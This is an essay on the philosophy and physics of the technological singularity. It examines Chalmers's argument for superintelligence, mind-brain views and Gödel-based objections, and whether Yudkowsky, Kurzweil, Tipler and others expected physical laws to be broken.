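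The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers thinks opponents of the argument have their best chance in challenging the proportionality thesis. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his paper two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

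The thesis is about how hard design problems get, not what designers are made of, so a materialist can reject it and a dualist can accept it. Metaphysics matters much more to the premise that people will create human-level AI.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers mainly supports that premise with an argument about copying the brain:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
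- If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and a machine does not have to work like a digital computer.

Chalmers supports the second step by arguing that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can follow anything made of them. Some critics thought he had underestimated the difficulty. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield pointed out that neurons keep adapting and aren't fixed components, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers answered that a simulation can include the adaptation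 too, and that it needs to match the brain only to within the brain's own background noise. The simulation has to behave as a particular person might have behaved, but it doesn't have to predict what that person will actually say.

Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence appears on only one planet in a billion billion, the only beings who wonder about it are on those planets, so its appearance here doesn't show that it was easy to evolve. Chalmers accepted that this weakened the argument and made it secondary to his argument from emulation.

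### Materialism and property dualism

Materialists have good reason to accept that the brain is a machine, but they don't have to accept that a computer can emulate it. Property dualists hold that conscious experience is something in addition to the physical facts. Some also hold that experience doesn't affect behaviour, which has only physical causes. These dualists can accept each step of the emulation argument as readily as a materialist can, because leaving experience out of the simulation wouldn't change what the simulation does.

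Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, separates three questions: what it takes to simulate a person's physical behaviour, what it takes to produce conscious awareness, and what it takes to explain that awareness. Each question has three possible answers, which gives 27 possible positions: computation is enough, physics is enough but computation is not, or even physics is not enough. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that computation is enough for all three. Chalmers agrees about behaviour and awareness, but holds that even physics is not enough to explain awareness. On his view, running the right program would produce a conscious mind, but a complete physical description wouldn't explain why.

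The argument for superintelligence depends on the question about behaviour, where Chalmers and Dennett agree. Materialism is therefore not necessary for the argument.

### A mind that moves the brain

Interactionist dualism is more of a threat to the argument. On this view, a non-physical mind acts on the brain, so physical parts alone don't account for everything the brain does. The neurophysiologist John Eccles, for example, proposed that the mind alters the probability that a nerve ending will release its chemical messenger. An emulation that included only the physical parts would leave out one of the causes of behaviour.

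Programmers might still be able to add the missing cause if the mind's influence followed a rule that a computer could calculate. They could include the rule without knowing that it described something non-physical. Chalmers has imagined creatures inside a computer simulation whose thinking runs on a separate program from the one that runs their surroundings. They would open each other's heads and find nothing that explained their behaviour, and Chalmers argues that they would reasonably become dualists. Yet their minds would be programs, so a mind can lie outside the physics of its world and still run on a computer. But if a real soul's choices followed no such rule, even the best emulation would go wrong wherever the soul made a difference.

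Interactionism also raises a problem for the step beyond human-level intelligence. Suppose a machine could think only if it received a soul, as in Turing's reply to the theological objection. Engineers might learn to build suitable bodies for souls without being able to control how clever the souls were. Their method, much like having children, would not be extendible.

Chalmers considers this kind of dualism perhaps the most important remaining objection to his premise, but he doesn't see much evidence for it. He is probably right. If minds act on neurons, neuroscientists should eventually find neurons doing things that their chemistry and electrical inputs don't explain, and so far they haven't. Chalmers adds that people know too little about the brain and consciousness to consider the matter settled.

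### Gödel's theorem and the physics of the brain

Penrose's position shows that materialism isn't sufficient either. He thinks that the brain obeys physical law, but that no computer can simulate the relevant law. His main reason is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements. For any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel constructed a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, it would be proving a falsehood. A consistent system therefore leaves the formula unproved, which makes the formula true, as people outside the system can see.

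Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that every machine corresponds to some formal system, so for every machine there is a truth it can't produce but a person can see. An engineer can build a second machine that produces the missing truth, but the second machine will have a missing truth of its own. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanical minds moves first by specifying one machine that can do everything a mind can do, and the opponent then finds a formula that machine can't prove but a mind can see is true.

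Even if the Lucas-Penrose argument is correct, it does little to rule out superintelligence. Lucas grants that machines may one day outdo people in nearly all respects, and that the question they cannot answer is niggling and even trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines are different, not that minds are superior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists "strong artificial intelligence" among the views that the argument would refute, but uses the term to mean a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. A machine could lack one of those abilities and still design better chips than anyone alive.

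The argument also has a well-known gap. A person can see that the formula is true only if they can see that the system is consistent. Chalmers points out that a formal system which captured human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and there's no reason to expect people could tell by looking at it that it was consistent. They could see that its formula is true if the system is consistent, but the system can prove that too.

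Penrose has a newer argument that avoids this gap. Suppose some formal system F captures everything I can prove. I trust my methods of proof, so I conclude that F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. Adding the statement "I am F" gives a larger system, F'. If I am F, then F' is also sound, and I can see that its Gödel formula is true. But F' cannot prove that formula, even though it should capture everything I can work out on the assumption that I am F. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so I am not F.

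Chalmers, drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, another critic of Penrose, thinks the fault lies in the assumption that I know my own methods to be sound. The sentence "I do not believe this sentence" illustrates the problem. If I believed it, it would be false, so if I am certain that I believe only truths, I conclude that I don't believe it. But then it is true, and I have just worked that out, so I do believe it. I have contradicted myself without assuming anything about computers. Penrose (1996) replied that people can consistently trust their own methods if they apply them only to statements that a particular computation never stops, which excludes the troublesome sentence.

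The restriction seems to remove the paradox. But to show that trusting oneself can be consistent, Penrose uses an imaginary oracle that is by definition always right about such computations. Real mathematicians make mistakes, so he has to replace them with an idealised one who doesn't. It's hard to see how anyone could work out from that ideal mathematician's powers which physical processes go on in a real brain.

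If Penrose is right after all, digital computers can't emulate the brain, and the emulation argument fails at its second step as long as "emulate" means running a program. But Chalmers notes that a singularity doesn't require AI to be a computer program. If brains evolved to use some non-computable quantum process, engineers might use it as well, as Kurzweil told his audience in 2002. The logician Selmer Bringsjord objected that ordinary computers can never create a machine from a more powerful class than their own. Chalmers answered that the relevant theorems apply to a computer working only with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and handle the right physical materials might build the more powerful machine from them.

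That leaves superintelligence possible but pushes back its expected arrival, because nobody knows how to build the kind of device Penrose's view would require, or even which physical process it should use. Pigliucci, another sceptic, also doubts that intelligence is algorithmic, and he makes clear on Rationally Speaking that he isn't appealing to dualism.

The table shows how each view of mind affects the argument, when intelligence means performance.

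| View of mind | Is the brain a machine? | Can a digital computer emulate it? | Can people build AI? | Effect on the steps to AI+ and AI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Yes | Yes, if its physics is computable | Yes, in principle | None |
| Property dualism | Yes | Yes, if its physics is computable | Yes, in principle | None |
| Interactionist dualism | Not entirely | Only if the mind's influence is computable | Unclear | May block the step to AI+ |
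| Non-computable physics | Yes | No | Probably, with the same physics | None obvious |

### Performance without understanding

The philosopher John Searle objects at a different point. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however well the program performs. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument in 1981 with an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to anything someone might say in a conversation of limited length.

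Searle's example depends on the room giving good answers, so his objection is about understanding and consciousness and leaves open how much a program can do. Chalmers sets the objection aside by stipulating that, in this argument, intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. A system that produces apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands them.

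The stipulation avoids the question that interested Searle, but the feedback loop in Good's argument works through designs, and a design for a faster chip is just as useful if the machine that produced it didn't understand it. Although a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, a simulated mathematician can produce a real proof. Chalmers replies that critics who would rather talk about understanding can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout the argument, and the same reasons will suggest that people can create machines that understand more than they do.

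Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, questioned whether machines could match human performance. He argued that human skill isn't a matter of following rules for manipulating symbols. But Chalmers observes that the brain could still be mechanical and work in some other way, for example as a network of simple connected units. Neural networks, which now dominate AI, are machines of roughly that kind.

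### Machines that don't copy the brain

Besides emulation, Chalmers described other routes, including machine learning, in which people create an initial system and a learning algorithm and expose the system to a suitable environment. Developers built today's leading AI systems this way, without having to scan a brain or settle what a mind is.

AI systems' scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains, have risen steeply since its release. Results like these are evidence for the premise about human-level AI. This evidence doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, because a materialist and an interactionist dualist can both check the answers.

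This evidence is incomplete, because mathematics problems with definite answers are only a small part of what people do, and a machine that excels at them may be poor at other work. Rising scores also don't show that the proportionality thesis is true, so they are little guide to how far improvement will go beyond human level. They don't refute Lucas or Penrose either, because a computer can in principle produce any finite list of correct answers. Lucas accepted that a machine could imitate any given piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could imitate every piece. But as machines do more of the mathematics that people care about, forecasts depend less on whether there is some formula they can't prove.

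### Consciousness and survival

Metaphysics matters a great deal to anyone considering uploading, which means transferring a person's mental processes from the brain to a computer. They need to know whether the upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be them. It would not be enough for the upload to behave just as they do.

Chalmers defends machine consciousness with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and still says they are conscious. If silicon can't support consciousness, then at some stage their experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. It would be very odd if replacing a single neuron extinguished a full conscious life. If experience faded, the person would at some point see only dim greys while sincerely reporting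 bright colours. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he expects consciousness to last throughout.

The argument doesn't rule them out, as he admits. It also assumes that silicon parts can do everything neurons do, which Penrose would deny. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological, as digestion is, can accept that people in this strange situation would be badly wrong about their own experience. Still, the argument puts pressure on them to say what neurons have that the replacements lack.

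Dennett was puzzled that Chalmers, a dualist, was so open to the idea that machines could be conscious. Chalmers answered that whether consciousness accompanies biological material or organisation is a separate question from whether it is identical to what it accompanies.

Survival is a harder question, because an upload might be conscious without being the original person. Chalmers gives arguments on both sides, which resemble Kurzweil's puzzle about the copy and the gradual replacement. Suppose that a scanner uploads Dave without harming him. The biological Dave still exists, so the digital one seems to be somebody else, and it's hard to see how destroying the biological Dave could turn the digital one into him. Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. He seems to survive each operation, and so to survive them all. Chalmers leans towards optimism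 but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

Philosophers in general are also divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31% favoured the view that the person would die. Among those who thought that being the same person over time depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who thought it depends on biology. All of these views are compatible with the appearance of a superintelligence.

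### Whether the self as a pattern is a hidden soul

Several critics say that believers in uploading still believe in a soul, under another name. Searle argued in his 1980 paper that the idea of mind as program makes sense only to someone who thinks, like a dualist, that the brain doesn't really matter to the mind. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objected to Moravec's picture of minds moving into computers because it treats information as though it could exist without a body. She argued that information always needs some medium and that a person's particular body shapes how they think.

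Pigliucci, in *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), compares consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every reaction in a leaf without producing any sugar. He suspects that people who expect a mind to leave its brain and carry on elsewhere are dualists without realising it. Susan Schneider, another philosopher, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a program is abstract, like an equation, so it has no location and can't cause anything, whereas minds cause people to act. She concludes that a mind cannot be a program, though it might be something that runs one.

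A functionalist can accept that last point, because a process that could run on various materials still needs one of them. They can reply to Pigliucci that simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar because sugar is a substance, while the products of thinking, such as plans and sentences, are not. This reply is good for intelligence but weaker for consciousness, because the two sides disagree about whether experience is more like sugar or more like a sentence.

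Schneider and Joseph Corabi have also objected that uploading could make a person disappear from Australia and appear in America without crossing the space between, which ordinary objects don't do. Chalmers answered that some objects do, and gave the example of Yale's move to New Haven in the eighteenth century. The university might have changed its location by decree, without passing through the places in between. Universities are physical institutions, so accepting that they can move this way doesn't require dualism.

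The functionalist answer removes the charge of dualism but makes survival less certain. If Dave is a particular process in a particular brain, then a copy is a second process, and Dave may die when the first one stops. If he is instead the general pattern that both processes share, he survives, but every other copy is Dave too, and he is the kind of abstract thing Schneider says no mind can be. Moravec accepted something like this in 1998, when he argued that minds exist whether or not any computer runs them, and the critics are right about him. Their case is weaker against Kurzweil, who worries about what happens to the original person after the copy is made. A machine that learned its abilities from scratch has no earlier self to preserve, so building one does not require settling whether people survive uploading.

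## Whether enthusiasts expected physical law to be broken

Searle and Pigliucci suspect that people who believe in uploading are dualists. Other critics accuse singularity enthusiasts in general of expecting machines to do things that physics forbids.

*Singularity*, an article on RationalWiki, a website that sets out to debunk pseudoscience, accuses enthusiasts of expecting physical law to be broken. It says they define the singularity as the point beyond which nobody can know anything about the world, and then describe that world at length, so nobody can correct their descriptions even when these contain "large inconsistencies with known principles of science". The closest it comes to an example is Teilhard's Omega Point, at which humanity would break out of time and space, but Teilhard was a priest writing in the 1940s, and his views are poor evidence of what people who work on computers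 expect.

Science Questions with Surprising Answers (2013), a site hosted by West Texas A&M University, makes a milder criticism. It calls infinite technological power attractive but scientifically unsound, and objects, among other things, that science places external limits on technology. Other critics calculate that the matter and energy in the observable universe can store only a finite amount of information, and conclude that physics doesn't allow a singularity, but their argument refutes only a mathematical singularity.

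RationalWiki's accusation concerns what enthusiasts believe, so the best evidence is what they wrote when asked directly about physical limits.

### The Extropians thread of 1997

The Extropians, transhumanists who gathered around Max More, argued about the future on an email list. In October 1997 one member, Ramez Naam, who later became a science-fiction novelist, suggested that physics should put some numerical bounds even on superintelligences that nobody could understand. He asked how much computing power fits into a given volume before the matter collapses into a black hole, how much the universe could supply, and how long a superintelligence from Earth would take to spread through the galaxy and beyond.

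Yudkowsky, who was eighteen, told him he was wrong. In a message headed "Re: Constraints on the 'singularity'", Yudkowsky (1997) challenged all comers to name a physical constraint on the "Powers", a word for superintelligences that Vinge had used in a novel, and promised to shoot each one down. He started with Naam's three:

- Matter with negative mass could cancel the mass of ordinary matter, so a computer of any size could fit into any volume without collapsing.
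- The universe's total computing power is infinite, because physics uses real numbers, whose digits never end, and a clever enough being might find a way to calculate with all of them.
- General relativity makes the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", so the Powers could fill the universe "in zero time, and finish before they started".

Near the end he caught himself using the phrase "theoretical maximum" and asked, "Whose theory?"

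This is very close to what RationalWiki complains about. Yudkowsky even opened with the argument from ignorance, comparing a person's attempt to predict a transhuman to simulating a modern computer chip on an abacus. But he then offered a physical mechanism for each answer, however far-fetched, and only "Whose theory?" suggests that the theories themselves might be wrong.

Sandberg objected that the challenge was useless unless Yudkowsky stuck to known physics, or to likely extensions of it that he marked as such. Otherwise he could always win by invoking "unobtainium, angels sent by the Omega Point or the pink unicorn force". Yudkowsky more or less accepted these terms the next day. He now asked for one practical limit that is mathematically unbreakable under the known laws of physics, and agreed that "maybe general relativity is wrong" would not count as an answer. But he also wrote "One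 flaw, no law", because he thought a single exception within known physics was enough to defeat a limit.

### Time loops and negative energy

His main exception was the Tipler cylinder, which Frank Tipler described in 1974. In general relativity, a spinning mass drags space and time around with it. Tipler considered an infinitely long and extremely dense cylinder whose surface moves at more than half the speed of light. The dragging near it is so strong that a traveller could circle the cylinder without overtaking a light beam and return before setting out. Physicists call such a path a closed timelike curve. A computer could use one to work on a problem for as long as necessary and send the answer back to the moment it started, so Yudkowsky argued that physics "explicitly permits computers that operate at infinite speeds".

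The equations have this solution, but nobody can build an infinitely long cylinder. Tipler suspected that a finite one might also work. In 1992, however, Stephen Hawking argued that creating time loops within a finite region would require negative energy.

Negative energy means less energy than empty space has, and small amounts of it exist. In the Casimir effect, two uncharged metal plates very close together in a vacuum exclude some of the electromagnetic fluctuations of empty space, and the energy between them falls slightly below zero. Sandberg pointed out that outside this special case, negative energy densities appear to break the conditions physicists normally assume matter obeys. He added that if negative matter existed, empty space ought to decay into it, because that would lower the total energy. Yudkowsky replied, "So do your computing between two charged plates!"

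He was wrong about the charge, and the quantities are hopeless. The energy per unit of plate area is

E/A = −π²ħc / (720a³),

where a is the gap between the plates, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. With plates of one square metre and a gap of a thousandth of a millimetre, the formula gives about −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, which would cancel the mass of roughly three hydrogen atoms. The plates weigh enormously more than that, so the total stays positive. A narrower gap gives more negative energy, but no real plates can come closer together than their own atoms allow. Physicists have also derived inequalities from quantum theory which show, in the cases they cover, that the more negative the energy is, the more briefly it can last. Nobody has proved that every way of collecting a large amount must fail, but nobody knows one that would work.

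Yudkowsky would have called this a practical difficulty. He argued that the burden of proof lay with those who believed in limits, because technology had advanced so fast and so many past claims of impossibility had failed. If known physical law allowed even one case in which a constraint didn't hold, he considered the constraint practical and thought a superintelligence might get around it.

But a solution to an equation shows only what would happen if the things it assumes existed. Newton's equations can describe the orbit of a planet with negative mass, but that is no evidence that such a planet exists. General relativity describes how space-time responds to matter but not what kinds of matter there are, so the Tipler cylinder shows only that this theory doesn't exclude time loops. Other parts of physics may still exclude them. Sandberg made a similar point about the shape of space-time.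 Gödel, the logician behind Lucas's argument, had found a rotating universe in which travellers could reach any place and time, but Sandberg saw no reason to think that we live in one.

Yudkowsky also broke his own rule when he said that the relativistic limits on speed "leak like a sieve", because the leaks he listed included quantum gravity and tachyons. Quantum gravity isn't a finished theory, and tachyons are hypothetical particles that nobody has detected, so neither belongs to known physics. In his two messages he mainly looked for loopholes and sometimes bet on new physics, but he never claimed that anything could break a true law.

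Naam (1997) complained that Yudkowsky had made a straw man of him. He had said explicitly that a future being might see past the apparent limits, but he thought that ending the discussion there was "sticking your head in the sand". He was right to reject that move, because an appeal to future discoveries can answer any objection and so gives no information about the future.

Yudkowsky states on his website that he considers everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". He doesn't mention the thread, so this alone doesn't show that he changed his mind about physics. His later remark that an intelligence explosion would run until it "hits physical limits" is better evidence that he did.

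He wasn't typical of the list even in 1997. Ten months earlier another member, John K. Clark, had posted things he was certain were impossible, with the odds that he was wrong. In *The Singularity and the Impossible*, Clark (1996) put those odds at one in ten billion for faster-than-light travel, and one in a billion for faster-than-light signals and for communicating with the past. He admitted that the odds came from gut feeling and were probably worthless. They look overconfident, because hardly anybody could make a billion such statements and be wrong only once. But Clark called immortality, uploading and superhuman intelligence "humdrum things" in the same post, so an enthusiast could expect all of those and still accept the speed of light as a final limit.

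Sandberg also accepted physical limits. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), he wrote that the laws of physics constrain intelligent beings whatever their motivations, culture or technology, and he set out to study those constraints for computers the size of planets.

### Kurzweil and the speed of light

Kurzweil sometimes talks in the way critics object to. *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), a talk published by Edge, said that intelligence would "trump cosmology" and overrule physical forces. He immediately explained that it would do this "not by literally repealing the natural laws" but by manipulating them with great subtlety. His example was an asteroid heading for Earth, which a civilisation with good enough technology would detect and destroy. A rocket that does this obeys the same laws as the asteroid, so Kurzweil is accepting physical law here,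 though in rather excited language.

He has found the speed of light harder to accept as a limit, probably because he believes in accelerating growth. In his account, computing power grows inwards, as engineers make parts smaller, and outwards, as they use more matter. He agrees that inward growth will approach a limit, after which only outward growth is left. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light can increase its volume only as the cube of time, which is much slower than the regular doublings he has extrapolated, so his trend can't continue without a way around the speed of light.

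Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* ends with a calculation that depends on getting around the speed of light. Kurzweil assumed that computing capacity grows a thousandfold each decade, or by a factor of 10^90 in thirty decades. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the particles in the universe represent about 10^90 bits. Kurzweil concluded that intelligence could saturate the whole universe within 300 years if the speed of light isn't a limit. If it is a limit, intelligence could spread at most 300 light years from Earth in that time, and our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

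Kurzweil stressed that the shortcut was a conjecture. He also said that quantum entanglement, a link between distant particles that looks instantaneous, transmits only randomness and can't carry a message. He was correct, and more careful than Yudkowsky, who had put a similar quantum effect on his list of leaks.

Kurzweil also argued that we are probably alone, because a civilisation only slightly ahead of ours would need just a few centuries to fill its part of the cosmos, and we see no sign that any has. But this argument counts somewhat against his wormhole shortcut. If nothing can travel faster than light, the lack of any sign means only that no civilisation within reach of us got there first. If wormholes can take a civilisation anywhere in 300 years, it means that none in the entire universe did, which is a much bigger coincidence. Kurzweil accepted that coincidence because, he said,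 we wouldn't be having the conversation if we weren't in the lead. That doesn't follow, because people could have the same conversation in a universe where somebody else was ahead but far away.

Three years later, Edge asked its contributors, *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* Kurzweil (2005) answered that people will find ways to get around the speed of light as a limit on communication, and he suggested two.

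One possibility was to change the speed of light itself. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit in what is now Gabon ran as a natural nuclear reactor. The physicists Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson studied the isotopes left behind and reported that alpha, the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism, seemed to have changed since then by 4.5 parts in 10^8. Since alpha is inversely proportional to the speed of light, Kurzweil reasoned that light might have sped up. If so, he argued, some change in conditions must have caused it, and engineers might learn to control those conditions and amplify the effect, just as aircraft designers exploit the slightly lower pressure of fast-moving air.

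This part of Kurzweil's answer depended on new physics. He said the result needed careful checking, and in 2006 Lamoreaux and two other physicists modelled the reactor more realistically and found no sign of a change. Even the original figure would have been a weak basis for hope. Alpha also depends on the charge of the electron and on Planck's constant, so a change in alpha wouldn't show that the speed of light had changed. And if light had sped up by the full 4.5 parts in 10^8, a signal to the nearest star, which takes just over four years, would arrive only about six seconds earlier.

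His other suggestion was a wormhole. Quantum fluctuations may constantly produce wormholes smaller than an atom, and a civilisation might enlarge one, or find a natural one left over from the Big Bang. Kurzweil thought a gap a few thousandths of a millimetre wide would be enough, because only microscopic robots and the information to run them would have to pass through. He cited an estimate by Sandberg that a wormhole one nanometre across could transmit 10^69 bits per second.

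Kurzweil relied on a 1988 paper by Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever, which describes how an advanced civilisation might make a wormhole. But he wrote that the builders would need to add energy, without mentioning that some of it would have to be negative. An ordinary wormhole collapses under its own gravity before even light can get through, and only negative energy would hold it open. So Kurzweil's loophole requires the same missing ingredient as Yudkowsky's negative matter. Morris and his colleagues also showed that a builder could turn such a wormhole into a time machine, which many physicists see as a reason to suspect that traversable wormholes are physically impossible.

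Kurzweil asked whether anyone would "be shocked" if somebody discovered subtle ways around the speed of light. Most physicists would be, because in relativity, if one observer sees a signal travel faster than light, another sees it arrive before it left. Even a subtle way around the limit would therefore threaten the order of cause and effect.

In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil states that the singularity will not make computation, memory or any other measurable quantity infinite. He puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, and notes that some theories allow as much as 10^120, which is still finite. He also suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that if a future civilisation could create and settle other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level.

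Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge had touched on the same question in letters about Moravec's equations for a singularity, written between 1999 and 2003. Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, but he wondered whether the world is finite. In both places he accepts the limit for a finite universe and hopes that there is more than one universe, or that ours goes on forever. An infinite universe wouldn't break any known law, but it wouldn't help much if the speed of light keeps anyone from reaching most of it.

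### Tipler's Omega Point

Kurzweil put his ideas about light to Tipler in an exchange that Terasem Journals published. He listed wormholes and the changing speed of light, and said a civilisation could transform the universe in a few centuries if the speed of light is not a limit, but would need billions of years if it is. Tipler answered that these suggestions "definitely contradict the laws of physics as they are now understood", and that the people behind them knew they were inventing new laws. He said that even superintelligent machines could not repeal the laws of physics.

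In the next part of the exchange in Terasem Journals, the two men argued about wormholes. Kurzweil said that recent papers had found them consistent with physical law, and Tipler replied that a theorem from about forty years earlier ruled them out. He evidently meant Robert Geroch's theorem of 1967, which shows, roughly, that nobody can create a new wormhole in a well-behaved space-time without also creating a time loop. That is a serious obstacle to making wormholes, but it doesn't exclude ones that have existed since the Big Bang, and it excludes new ones only if time loops are impossible. Kurzweil therefore had the stronger argument on this point. It was also odd for Tipler to treat time loops as impossible, since he had himself studied how they might form.

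Tipler proposed his own way around the light barrier and insisted that it needed no new physics. The proposal is part of his theory of the Omega Point, a name he took from Teilhard. Nanotechnology Now's glossary of *extropian sites* defines the Omega Point as a possible future state in which intelligence controls the whole universe and the amount of information it processes and stores tends to infinity. Tipler's version requires the universe to eventually stop expanding and collapse.

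As a universe collapses, light takes less and less time to cross it. Suppose that one crossing takes a billion years, the next half a billion, and so on, halving each time. Infinitely many crossings then fit into two billion years, so a mind spread across the universe could exchange infinitely many messages with itself before the end. Collapse also releases energy. If the universe shrinks faster in some directions than in others, it heats up unevenly, and machines could run on the temperature differences, which grow without limit. The inhabitants could therefore think infinitely many thoughts in a finite time, and to them life would seem to go on forever. Tipler expected them to simulate everyone who had ever lived, which was his version of the resurrection of the dead.

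In the simplest models of a collapsing universe, light has time for only a few crossings before the end. So Tipler thought that living beings would have to steer the collapse, making the universe shrink along one axis and then another so that light could keep crossing it. He told Kurzweil that general relativity contained mechanisms for this, but that they work only while the universe is collapsing.

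In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and therefore further away, than they would have been if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe, which meant that the expansion was speeding up. If whatever drives the acceleration stays constant, the universe will never collapse, so the Omega Point will never come. Tipler replied that future civilisations would stop the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter on an immense scale, through a process that nobody has observed. More recent surveys have found hints that the acceleration may be weakening, so a collapse remains conceivable, but there is no good evidence that one will happen.

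When Tipler proposed the Omega Point, it predicted something infinite without breaking any known physical law. It is therefore probably the best counterexample to the idea that anyone who expects an infinity must have abandoned physics. But it depended on an assumption about our universe that seems to be wrong, and after 1998 Tipler could defend it only by assuming that life would one day control the universe's expansion.

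### Vinge and his commentators

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. He collected comments from 13 of them, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

Some of the comments took physical limits for granted. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, whom Nielsen (1998) quoted in the discussion that followed, thought that adding a simple "resistive term", some kind of friction, to the equation would remove the singularity. He added that those who passed through a singularity would still have to live with the laws of the universe and wouldn't fly faster than light. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. David Brin, a novelist trained in physics, didn't mention limits. He believed that a singularity was likely, but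 warned readers to remember that it belonged to a long tradition of hopes for transcendence.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, had an example that comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge of the previous year. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns state A into AA and state B into BB. Quantum mechanics also allows the combined state A + B, and it requires the machine to act on each part separately, so the result is AA + BB. But a true copy of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B), or AA + AB + BA + BB, which is a different state, so the machine can't copy A + B. Better engineering can't remove this limit, because it follows from the mathematics of the theory. Yudkowsky might have answered that quantum mechanics could work differently near a time loop, but he had agreed not to bet on new physics.

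In his replies, Vinge accepted known limits as a working assumption but kept an open mind about new physics. He granted that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are unattainable. He agreed with Benford that his singularity doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite, and he didn't expect superhumans to calculate effectively with infinite numbers. But he thought some of the barriers we regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part". He also wrote that a wilder possibility, that superhumans might somehow "leak out", no longer seemed starkly impossible to him after he read Greg Egan's science fiction.

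Two comments in Hanson's collection describe physics evaporating or being rewritten, but neither predicts a violation of physical law. Yudkowsky predicted that our physics would evaporate along with our bodies and our society. He meant that nature is wasteful, because a basketball in flight uses a vast number of particles to follow a simple curve. A superintelligence would turn the matter into a computer and simulate the basketball instead. The computer would still obey physics, so Yudkowsky was accepting physical law, though his prediction is frightening. Damien Broderick mentioned scenarios that included a wholesale rewriting of the laws of physics, but only to distinguish them from Vinge's more modest claim about prediction. Even such a rewriting would count as new physics rather than a violation of physical law.

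### Whether the fall of past limits is a guide

None of these writers expected a true physical law to fail. In their bolder moments, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both argued from history that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, so today's limits will probably fall too.

Experts have been wrong many times. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Kurzweil likes to recall that people laughed at the plan to read the human genome in fifteen years, because it would have taken thousands at the speed of the first machines. These sceptics underestimated what engineers could do, but no law of physics forbade either achievement. Birds were already flying when Kelvin wrote, and every dividing cell copies a whole genome in hours.

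The record for conservation laws is very different. Inventors have tried for centuries to build machines that produce energy from nothing, and in 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped looking at their designs. Around 1930, some energy seemed to vanish in a type of radioactive decay, and Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle was carrying it off, and physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. In 2011 an experiment in Italy seemed to contradict relativity when it reported that neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, but the cause turned out to be mainly a loose cable. These cases are much more relevant than aeroplanes to whether the light-speed limit will be broken.

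New physics has also added limits that enthusiasts would like to escape. Newton's mechanics had no maximum speed, and Einstein's revision introduced one. Before quantum mechanics, there was no reason to think that exactly copying an unknown physical state was impossible in principle. A future revision could just as easily add limits as remove them.

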